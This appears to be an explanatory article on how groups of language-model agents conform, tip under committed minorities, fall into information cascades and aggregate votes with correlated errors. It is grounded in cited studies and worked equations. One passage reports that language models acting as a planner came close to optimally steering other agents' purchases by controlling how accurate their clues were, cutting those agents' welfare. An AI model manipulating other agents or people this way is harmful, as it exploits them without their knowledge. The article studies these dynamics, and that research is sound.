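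The percentages are less reliable than the boundary. The response stayed S-shaped across all five prompt wordings the researchers tried, but β and h shifted enough between wordings that a pair could cross the boundary. Larger models in the study tended to have higher β, though the evidence is weaker within model families. The larger model usually had the higher β in all three families compared, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

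De Marzo and colleagues call a group on its disfavoured view "misaligned", but their measurement doesn't support so strong a word. They compare the group with the side that the same model takes from an even split, and for most of the pairs no outside standard makes that side correct. The bias h also differs slightly from individual bias, because the researchers estimate it from an agent that is looking at a list of peers. Nor does a finite group necessarily persist in the disfavoured view forever, because an unlikely run of choices can carry it past its point of no return. Such runs become much rarer as the group grows, so a large group can stay on the disfavoured view for far longer than any experiment lasts.

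### What a committed minority does

So far every agent could change its mind. A *committed minority* consists of agents who always give the same answer whatever their peers do. They alter the list that everyone else reads. Let z be the number of committed agents per ordinary agent, and suppose they all hold A. If m is the average opinion of the ordinary agents, the average across everyone is

$$m_{\text{tot}} = \frac{m+z}{1+z},$$

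and the ordinary agents are in balance when

$$m = \tanh\bigl(\beta(m_{\text{tot}}+h)\bigr).$$

The *tipping point* is the value of z at which the balance on the B side disappears. As before, we find it by looking for the point where the group no longer returns to balance after a small change in m. For β = 2 and h = 0, the tipping point is z = 0.19, or about 19 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones, which is 16 percent of all agents.

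The next table shows a group that starts on B. The minority committed to A grows from zero to 20 agents per 100 ordinary ones, then shrinks back to zero. The percentages refer only to ordinary agents.

| Committed agents per 100 ordinary agents | Ordinary agents holding A as the minority grows | Ordinary agents holding A as the minority shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 98% |
| 18 | 13% | 98% |
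| 20 | 98% | 98% |

A minority of up to 18 committed agents persuades few others, but a minority of 20 overturns the group's view. There is little sign of this change as the minority grows from 10 to 18.

The right-hand column shows why the new view can outlast the minority. An agent responds to the opinions on its list and has no record of how they got there. After the change, 98 of every 100 ordinary agents on the list hold A, which is enough to keep each of them choosing A after the committed agents have gone. Bringing the group back to B would take more than 19 agents per 100 committed to B. Physicists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*. Iron, for example, can stay magnetic after the magnet that magnetised it is removed.

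When a group is biased toward one view, a smaller minority can move it to that view than away from it. With β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.2, moving the group to the favoured view takes about 4 committed agents per 100 ordinary ones, while moving it to the disfavoured view takes about 40. If the bias is greater than $h_c$, a large enough minority can still keep the group on the disfavoured view, but only while the minority is present.

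De Marzo and colleagues observed both patterns in Gemma 3 27B. For the pair on gender and sex, they added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones, and the ordinary agents kept the new view after the committed agents left. For the pair on renewable energy, they added 225 committed agents, and the group still returned to its original view afterwards. Across all the models, the observed tipping points clustered around those calculated from β and h. For some pairs, the tipping point was below 10 percent.

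The width of the hysteresis is harder to judge. To trace it, the experimenters changed the size of the minority in small steps and gave the group 50 updates to settle after each one. If an update means one agent answering once, as it does elsewhere in the study, each of the 50 ordinary agents answered about once per step. Some groups may still have been changing when the minority's size changed again, which would make the gap between the outward and return paths look wider than it is. The tests in which the committed agents left altogether are better evidence that a new view can last.

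### Why the tipping point varies so much

Researchers usually start from a theoretical figure that comes from the minimal naming game. In 2011 Xie and colleagues added agents who never drop their word or learn another. Once these agents exceeded roughly a tenth of the group, the rest adopted the word in sharply less time. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of this and related work, gives the threshold as 9.57 percent for a group in which anyone can meet anyone.

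In that model, a committed minority below the tipping point would also eventually win. Its members never give up their word, so the group can never fully agree on another one, and full agreement on theirs is the only state that cannot change. But in a large group this would take extremely long. The tipping point therefore separates fast change from change so slow that it hardly matters, and any experiment with a time limit measures it only approximately.

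People seem to need a larger minority to change a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), participants established a convention by playing a coordination game, and then a group of confederates pushed for a different one. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 people earned money for agreeing, and minorities below 25 percent failed. In a group of 20, going from four confederates to five is roughly the difference between failure and success. The 25 percent figure comes from one experimental design and does not apply everywhere. Ashery and colleagues cite observational work that puts the threshold at 30 to 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and other work in which as few as 0.3 percent of people set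 off a change in language or custom.

In experiments with the letters Q and M, Ashery and colleagues started each group in agreement by filling every agent's memory with the same letter, then introduced agents committed to the other one. The committed share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 70B, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B, which is a majority.

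Much of this spread came from which letter the group already held. M was the stronger convention, the one that groups tended to reach when they started with no history, and displacing it took a larger minority than displacing Q. The difference between 4 and 40 committed agents in the calculation above reflects the same asymmetry. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q for M even without committed agents. They behaved like a group whose bias is greater than $h_c$, which cannot stay at the disfavoured view.

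*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, an August 2026 benchmark of twelve small open models, tested committed minorities of 10 to 40 percent in groups of 24. It defined the tipping point as the smallest minority share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Tipped at 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
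| Tipped at 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| Tipped at 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 |
| Not overturned at any share up to 40% | Gemma 2, Mistral 7B |
| Formed no convention to overturn | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Not run | R1-Distill |

None of the seven measured tipping points falls in the 21 to 25 percent range that the benchmark takes from Centola's experiment, but the estimates are coarse because only a few minority shares were tested. Model size does not explain why some tipping points were higher than others. Among the four Qwen3 models, the largest was the easiest to overturn and the second largest was the hardest.

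Such a wide range is less surprising than it looks, because small differences in how an agent reads its memory can move the tipping point a long way. Imagine, as a simplification, that an agent remembers its last five partners and switches to the new name when at least k of them used it. Let p be the committed share of the group and q the chance that a random partner uses the new name. Then

$$q = p + (1-p)\,F_k(q),$$

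where $F_k(q)$ is the chance that at least k of five partners used it. The tipping point is the smallest p above which the new name spreads to everyone.

| Partners out of five needed before an agent switches | Committed share of the group at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 80% |

Between the second and third rows, one extra partner more than doubles the tipping point. Language models don't follow a rule this rigid, but the table covers about the same range as the experiments. It also suggests that language models have no single tipping point, since two models that both follow the majority can differ in how much disagreement it takes to change them.

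### Does a larger group follow its majority more closely?

The two studies of the majority force, β, disagree about how it changes with group size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, using the letters k and z, found that β falls as groups grow, at least once they are large enough. De Marzo and colleagues, using the opinion pairs, found that between 20 and 500 agents β stays level or rises slightly, while the bias h shrinks.

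If β falls as groups grow, a large enough group loses its majority altogether, and no view can persist in it, whether or not its members favour that view. If β holds steady while h shrinks, larger groups can more easily get stuck in a view their members would not choose alone. At β = 2, for example, such a view can last only if h is below about 0.27, so it would die out at h = 0.3 but could persist at h = 0.2.

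Several differences between the studies could explain their results. The letters study used models from 2023 and 2024 and told each agent that the list showed its friends, while the opinions study used newer models and described the others as AI agents. The opinions study also based its comparison on only three models and three pairs of opinions. The difference in models may be the most likely explanation. In the letters study, the strongest models kept a high β in groups of up to 1,000 agents, so the newer models might also show a decline, but only in groups larger than 500. Nobody appears to have run the same models through both versions, which would show whether the choice of models explains the results.

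Flint and colleagues found that larger groups settle more reliably on the word that their model's reactions favour. This seems to conflict with the shrinking bias, but their groups started without any history. A large group that starts on the disfavoured side of the point of no return stays there just as reliably. The starting position matters more in a large group because chance can no longer move the group away from it.

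### What bare opinions leave out

In both studies of the majority force, an agent sees only a list of names and labels, without reasons, so it can learn only how many agents are on each side. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Marzo describing the letters study as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents are rewarded for matching, but a reward for being right could just as well lower β by giving an agent a reason to trust its own judgment over the list.

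The agents' lack of memory may matter less than it seems. If each agent kept its current opinion half the time and followed the measured rule the other half, the group would change half as fast, but its resting points and tipping point would stay the same, because both depend only on what agents do when they reconsider. Agents in the naming games did have memories, and committed minorities still overturned their conventions. None of these experiments tested agents that remember why they hold a view.

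Every agent also saw every other agent. In a larger system, an agent would probably see only some of the others and respond to the majority among them. The group could then split into regions that each agree internally, which the equations for a single m cannot describe.

All the agents in a group were copies of one model, with the same β and h. Mixing models would soften the group's response but would not necessarily remove a shared bias. De Marzo and colleagues compared the nine models' biases across the opinion pairs and found that most pairs of models had similar biases, with the strongest similarity between models from the same family.

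The opinions study also set GPT-5 mini to its lowest reasoning effort and turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen models. A model that first reasoned about the merits of "gun control" and "gun rights" might show a larger bias or a smaller majority force. It might show neither if it treated the list as one more argument for the majority. The equations would still apply if its choices followed the same curve, but researchers would have to measure β and h again.

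## Why can learners who each reason well copy their way to a wrong answer?

In the experiments on majority force, an agent saw how many others held each view, and neither view was correct. Suppose instead that the question has a right answer and that each agent has some evidence of its own. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that seeing one another's choices can lead such a group to settle on a wrong answer and stay there, even though no member makes an error of reasoning. In this situation, called an *information cascade*, each newcomer copies earlier choices and ignores its own evidence.

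### Why the third agent ignores its own clue

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the simplest version of the model. For example, a line of agents might have to decide whether a software update caused an outage, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Each agent reads a different log file, which points to the right answer with probability p = 0.7, and then announces yes or no. Later agents see the earlier announcements but not the logs behind them.

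The first agent has only its own log, so it announces the answer that log supports. The second agent can therefore tell which answer the first agent's log supported. If its own log supports the same answer, it announces that answer too. If not, the two logs cancel out, and we assume for now that an undecided agent goes with its own log. So later agents can also tell from the second announcement which answer the second agent's log supported.

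Now suppose that both agents said yes and the third agent's log points to no. By Bayes' rule, the odds of yes against no are

$$\frac{p \cdot p \cdot (1-p)}{(1-p)\cdot(1-p)\cdot p} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At p = 0.7 the odds are 7 to 3, so yes is still 70 percent likely and the third agent says yes. It would have said yes whatever its log showed, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its announcement. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third and also says yes, as does every agent after it. The hundredth agent hears 99 agents say yes, but only the first two agents' answers depended on their logs.

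### How often the group gets it wrong

If the first two agents disagree, their logs cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. The agents can therefore be taken in pairs. A pair agrees on the right answer with probability p² and on the wrong one with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise the next pair starts again. The chance that the cascade is correct is then

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

Haddadan and Gao (2026) prove the same formula in *Social Learning of Ranking* by treating one answer's lead over the other as the winnings of a gambler who stops when two ahead or two behind.

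At p = 0.7 the formula gives 0.49/0.58, or 84 percent, so 16 percent of groups settle on the wrong answer. If 101 agents pooled their logs and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 50,000 times. The agents have enough evidence between them, but once a cascade starts, none of them adds to what the others know. The order of the logs can also decide the outcome. Two logs pointing to yes followed by two pointing to no produce a cascade on yes, while the reverse order produces a cascade on no.

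The probability of a correct cascade depends on what undecided agents do. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, they toss a coin, and the probability is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)).

| Accuracy of one clue | Correct cascade if undecided agents follow their own clue | Correct cascade if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 57% |
| 60% | 69% | 63% |
| 70% | 84% | 75% |
| 80% | 94% | 86% |
| 90% | 99% | 94% |

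If agents break ties by tossing a coin, the second yes may come from an agent whose log pointed to no, so the cascade rests on weaker evidence. An agent that slightly overrated its own log would follow it instead of tossing the coin, which would help every later agent. People may help each other in the same way. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of many social learning experiments, which found that people follow their own information more often than is best for them.

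Cascades can also form when a question has more than two possible answers. In Banerjee's model, the answer can be any number between 0 and 1, and only the exact number earns a reward. Some agents receive no clue, and the rest receive one that is either exactly right or worthless. Later agents may copy an earlier agent's number exactly, because it has some chance of being right, while a slightly different number has almost none. Arithmetic problems are similar, since 407 is no better than 398 when the answer is 408.

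### When everyone sees the same clue

Suppose that every agent also reads the same status report, which is right 80 percent of the time. Before an agent checks its log, the odds that the report is right are 4 to 1. If the log points the other way, the agent multiplies these odds by 3/7 and gets 12 to 7, a 63 percent chance that the report is right. Even the first agent therefore follows the report whatever is in its log. Others can't learn anything about the log from its announcement, so the second agent is in the same position and follows the report too.

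The whole group adopts the report's answer by the same mechanism whether it is right or wrong, so no agent can tell from the agreement whether the answer is correct. When the report is right, even the 30 percent of agents whose logs were misleading are right from the start, but when it is wrong, every agent adopts an answer that only about 30 percent of the logs support.

The report is more accurate than any single log, but it makes most agents in a long line worse off. With the report, every agent is right 80 percent of the time. Without it, the first two agents are right 70 percent of the time, the next two 78 percent, and the fifth 82 percent, with later agents approaching 84 percent. The report helps the first four agents but harms everyone after them, because it stops the early agents from revealing their logs. It would have to be more than 84 percent accurate to help the later agents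 too.

A slightly better-informed agent that chooses first has much the same effect, because everyone after it defers to its one clue. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected judges from swaying the others.

Someone who controls the quality of the private clues can exploit this copying without lying. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that chooses how accurate each agent's clue will be. Suppose the planner wants sales, and earlier purchases have made it 65 percent likely that a car is good. If the next buyer's clue is only 64 percent accurate, that buyer will buy whatever the clue suggests, and so will the one after. In simulations where the car was bad, such planners cut the agents' welfare by 40 to 50 percent. Language models acting as the planner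 came close to the mathematically optimal strategy.

### Copying without weighing the evidence

The agents described so far work out what each choice reveals. Research on cultural evolution, which Bikhchandani and colleagues trace to Boyd and Richerson (1985), usually has agents follow a mechanical rule instead. In *conformist copying*, a newcomer looks at three randomly chosen group members. If all three agree, it copies them. If they split two to one, it copies the majority with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D ranges from 0 to 1. At D = 0, this is the same as copying one of the three at random, and at D = 1, the newcomer always copies the majority.

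Let x be the share of the group that holds one view. Adding up the possible samples gives the share among the newcomers:

$$x' = x + D\,x(1-x)(2x-1).$$

The last factor is positive when x is above one half and negative when it is below, so any D above zero makes the majority view spread. With D = 1, a share of 60 percent grows to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 percent over five rounds. A share of 40 percent shrinks to 3 percent in the same time.

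Conformist copying favors the most common answer whether or not it is right, so the result depends on where the group starts. If a large group of agents first answer from their own logs, about 70 percent begin with the right answer, and nearly everyone then adopts it. On a misleading question that only 40 percent get right at first, the right answer nearly disappears. Simple copying after independent answers can therefore do better than careful reasoning by agents who answer one after another, where 16 percent of groups settle on the wrong answer even though 70 percent of the clues are right.

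### What breaks a cascade

A cascade among careful reasoners is fragile, however long it has lasted. Suppose 100 agents have said yes, and someone then publishes a new log that points to no. The 100 announcements contain only two logs' worth of evidence, which gives odds of 49 to 9 in favor of yes, and the new log reduces these to 7 to 3. An agent whose own log also points to no is now undecided and goes with its own log, which breaks the cascade. The possibility that the facts have changed can also break a cascade. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, a 10 percent chance that the right answer has been drawn again is enough to make the next agent use its own clue.

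An agent that treats the 100 announcements as 100 separate pieces of evidence would not change its answer. A wrong answer may therefore be harder to correct in a group whose members go by how many others give each answer, as the models in the experiments on majority force seem to, than in one whose members reason as the theory assumes.

Strong private evidence can also break a cascade. In the outage example, no log is more than 70 percent reliable, so two matching announcements always outweigh an agent's own log. An agent that reproduced the outage on a test machine could disregard those announcements. Smith and Sørensen showed that a group is sure to learn the truth in the long run only if private evidence is *unbounded*, meaning that the next agent might have evidence strong enough to overrule the earlier agents, however many of them have agreed.

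*A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (Ban and Koren, 2020) works out an example in which each agent's clue has its own accuracy, between 50 percent and some maximum, that only that agent knows. The table shows how likely a run of identical choices is to be wrong.

| Identical choices so far | Maximum accuracy 55% | Maximum 77% | Maximum 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 46.3% | 30.4% | 16.7% |
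| 4 | 45.4% | 25.7% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 45.0% | 23.4% | 5.6% |

In the first two columns, the chance of error levels off at 45 and 23 percent as more agents agree. In the last column it keeps falling towards zero, because wrong runs break more easily than right ones. Under Ban and Koren's formulas, the next agent after eight identical choices has about an 11 percent chance of choosing differently if the eight are wrong, but only a 0.3 percent chance if they are right. As the run grows, the first probability falls so slowly that a wrong run is certain to break eventually, while the second falls fast enough that a right run can last forever.

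Agents can also pass on their reasons. If each agent in the line published its log along with its answer, later agents would have more and more evidence, and the group would almost surely reach the truth. Sharing reasons has this effect only if the reasons contain the evidence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that more capable models write such authoritative justifications that later agents are less likely to dissent. It reports over 99.9 percent agreement among models with at least 70 billion parameters, and almost no correction of errors. The agreement figure alone does not establish a cascade, because similar models reading the same application might have agreed without seeing each other's answers.

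A simpler remedy is to collect every agent's answer before any of them sees a peer's, then vote. If agents must answer in turn, a few of them, which Haddadan and Gao call "stubborn", can ignore the others' answers. Unlike a committed minority, stubborn agents follow their own clues, so their answers still carry information about the truth.

Haddadan and Gao also show that a group can get many comparisons wrong and still identify a set of top items. Their agents rank a list by comparing two items at a time, and each comparison can end in its own cascade. Some pairs end up permanently in the wrong order, but the best items still win most of their comparisons, so combining the results can pick them out. The size of the set has to grow slowly with the length of the list, but with a very small number of stubborn agents, a fixed size becomes possible.

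More copying is sometimes better. *Informative Imitation* (2026) studies agents that see only their last few predecessors and cannot tell how long a run of identical choices has lasted. In this setting, runs become more informative when agents without evidence join them more readily. This is plausibly because uninformed agents that break away interrupt good runs as well as bad ones. If they copy instead, a run is more likely to end because an agent has evidence against it.

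### A herding theorem for language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, prove that language-model agents that act one after another will herd. In each agent, a language model reads a private text and reduces it to one of a few labels. A separate program then combines the label with the public belief by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action but not the label. With probability 1, after a finite number of agents, the public belief stops changing and every later agent takes the same action.

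The theorem still holds if each agent also shares its label with the next L agents, for any fixed L. Seeing recent labels makes agents harder to sway, but a fixed number of labels provides only limited evidence, which the public belief can outweigh. Sharing evidence can prevent this only if agents keep passing on old evidence as well as new.

The proof assumes a finite number of possible truths, labels and actions, and agents that know how reliable the labels are and always take the best action. It shows that the agents will agree, but not that they will be wrong. As an illustration, Jain and Krishnamurthy had Mixtral-8x7B judge from a user's posts whether the user was spreading hate speech. The model's labels were right 80 percent of the time. Both runs they show ended in a cascade, one of them on the wrong verdict.

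The Bayesian program causes the herding, and it would do so with any other source of labels that had the same accuracy. But when a chatbot reads its peers' answers and writes its own, its private clue may still slightly shift the probabilities of its answers, however many peers agree. Experiments are needed to show whether such a model herds.

### Putting models through the game

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to diagnose a patient, assess a legal case or classify an investment. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt gave the accuracy of the clue and the advisers as 66.7 percent in the medical task, 55 percent in the legal one and 70 percent in the investment one. The experimenters estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight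 that Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The models treated human and AI advisers alike. When the evidence was evenly balanced, they followed their own clue 40 percent of the time in the legal task and 61 percent in the investment task. If agents in a real line weighed advice as the models did in the legal task, the second agent would copy the first, and the group's answer would then rest on a single clue that is right 55 percent of the time. If they weighed advice as in the investment task, the second agent would use its own clue, but the third would still copy the first two if they agreed.

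The advisers followed a script, so the experiment tested single decisions rather than a line of learners deciding in turn. Each level of accuracy also appeared in only one task, so the models may have relied on the advisers in legal cases because of something about those cases rather than because the evidence was weak. Arghal and colleagues found the opposite tendency when language models played car buyers. Their agents overreacted to clues that contradicted their prior belief, so they ignored a clue only when the public belief was stronger than Bayes' rule requires.

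Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment first run with 32 financial professionals, using four models instead: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The models traded an asset after seeing its price, the record of earlier trades and a private clue that was right 70 percent of the time. In one version, the price already reflected everything the earlier trades revealed, so following one's own clue was always best. The models did so in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. The models never followed the crowd against their clue.

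In the other version the price adjusted too slowly, and following the crowd would have been profitable in 37 percent of the models' decisions, but they never followed it. In one case the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its clue was good and 30 if it was bad, as though nobody had traded. The earlier trades raised those values to 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either clue. These models avoided bad cascades by learning nothing from their peers. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the best decision, the models followed the crowd profitably in 47 percent of decisions.

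*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger herding. It adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the adaptation, 168,480 agents on 13 models each chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others were divided into 16 groups per model and saw how many times earlier agents in their group had recommended each song.

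In all 13 models, agents that saw how many recommendations each song had received distributed their own recommendations differently from agents that chose independently. The average gap was about nine times as large as among people when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most recommended came first. When the most recommended songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, and this held for every model. Reasoning models herded less than the others.

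In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices also matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had. The models' groups showed no such improvement on average when the most recommended songs were listed first. The comparison with people is loose because they heard music and the models read lyrics. There is also no right answer about which song is best. But the design does reproduce the loss of evidence that drives a cascade. Each agent reads the lyrics of only four songs, so no agent learns that a song is good if nobody picks it. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 titles instead of four, the herding weakened but did not disappear.

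Differences between the tasks may explain why Hansen and Lee's models ignored the crowd and these models followed it. The traders had a clue with a stated accuracy, so they could calculate a value without considering anyone else. An agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles had little information except the counts.

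## How often is the majority answer of several models right?

Agents can avoid a cascade if each one answers before seeing the others' answers and a program then picks the most common answer. How often that answer is right depends on how accurate the agents are and whether they make the same mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right when voters' mistakes are unrelated, a result known as the *jury theorem*.

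Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of N voters, an odd number, independently picks the right one with probability p. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k>N/2} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

With nine voters and p = 0.7, the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes are 0.172, 0.267, 0.267, 0.156 and 0.040, so the majority is right with a probability of about 0.90. As the group grows, this probability rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below it.

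| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 9 right | Majority of 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |

In a large group, the share of correct votes settles close to p, each voter's chance of being right, so the majority is right if p is above one half and wrong if p is below it. Adding voters therefore makes the majority less likely to be right on a question that most of them get wrong.

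The size of the lead also matters. Opposing votes cancel out, so when each voter is right 70 percent of the time, a 5–4 majority is no more reliable than a single voter. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with 14 advisers who are each 70 percent accurate. Their majority is right 94 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time after an 8–6 split. A lead of two is as strong as the two matching clues that start a cascade. Some dissent is normal, though. With 20 independent advisers who are each 90 percent accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers disagree with the rest 61 percent of the time.

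### When voters share their mistakes

Models have *correlated errors* if they tend to get the same questions wrong. The correlation ρ is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions. If each model is wrong on 30 percent of questions and ρ is 0.44, each is wrong on 61 percent of the questions the other gets wrong.

Statisticians convert this correlation into an effective number of voters. If each voter's error has variance σ², the average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The number of independent voters that would give the same variance is therefore

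$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Nine voters with ρ = 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent voters (9/4.52). Adding more voters can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.3 here.

The formula measures how noisy an average is, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. For example, copies of one model might each be right 90 percent of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10 percent of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Each copy is then right 70 percent of the time overall, and the correlation between copies is 0.57. A vote among nine copies is nearly always right on the ordinary questions and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right 75 percent of the time, and adding more copies would not improve that.

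A vote among many copies of a model finds its *modal answer*, the one it gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this with 13 open models and teams of up to 30 copies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3 percent of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54.4 percent of the time, but voting did little better than a single copy. The scores were low partly because the prompts asked for the answer before the explanation. Averaging rough numerical estimates also helped little, because the copies tended to miss in the same direction. It raised the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth from 31.6 to 33.4 percent.

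### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models can still agree on a wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face that covered 349 models and Stanford's Helm, which covered 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on Helm and 42 percent on Hugging Face. Picking at random among the wrong options would have produced matches 33 percent of the time on Helm and 13 percent on Hugging Face.

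When models were wrong, the more accurate ones gave the same wrong answer more often. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of their "errors" as they improve. But mistakes in the key can't easily explain why a majority vote does worse than one of the models voting.

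*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found such cases with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct.

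| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Shortfall from independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22 points |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14 points |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 8 points |

On a fourth test, in which the models picked the better of two responses, the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 91 percent, whereas independent voters would have been right on nearly all of them.

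Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them, then estimated how well independent voters would do. Accounting for this disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall. But items that people find easy can still mislead models. The models often labeled items as contradictions when people did not, so they may have shared a stricter definition of "contradiction" rather than a gap in knowledge. A vote among them would reproduce their shared judgment in either case.

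*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. The majority vote scored 0.843, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above the average model, so it was a better choice than a random model for someone who didn't know which one was best.

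At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. The 98.4 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer and voting fails to extract it.

### Does a shared origin matter?

The evidence appears to conflict on whether models from the same company share more mistakes than models from different companies. If they do, a developer could make a majority vote more accurate by mixing companies.

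| Evidence | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Matching wrong answers | 6.6 points higher for the same company, and 7.6 for the same base architecture |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Matching wrong answers | 2.2 points higher for the same company |
| Kim and colleagues, 20 models rating résumés | Correlation of errors against human ratings | 0.02 higher for the same company, which could be chance |
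| Manrique and colleagues | All matching answers, right or wrong | Models group by accuracy, not company |

In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave answers more like Gemini's than like those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison includes right answers. Opus scored 0.869 and Gemini 0.905, so both were right, and therefore agreed, on at least 77 percent of the questions. The result doesn't contradict the finding that a shared origin makes *errors* more alike.

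But the effect of origin is modest. On Helm, when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of their errors that match rises by about 13 points, much more than when two models share a company. On Hugging Face, the increase is only about 5 points, less than the effect of a shared company or architecture. Company names are also an imperfect guide to origin. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both failed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using models from different companies probably helps a little, but it won't make their votes independent.

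### Giving some models more weight

Equal votes are the best rule only when the voters are equally accurate. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that if errors are independent, the best weight for a model that is right with probability x on questions with K options is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

With two options, a model that is 90 percent accurate gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is 70 percent accurate gets 0.85. The stronger model should therefore outvote two of the weaker ones, but not three.

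A developer without an answer key doesn't know these accuracies. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from the pattern of agreement among the models. The program starts with a guess at each model's reliability and uses it to calculate how likely each proposed answer is to be right. It then raises its estimates for models that tended to give likely answers, lowers the others, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. With nine small models and 1,560 questions, a majority vote scored 63.0 percent and the best model 75.0 percent. Weighting the models by estimated reliability scored 76.9 percent with eight sampled answers from each model, and 72.3 percent with only one.

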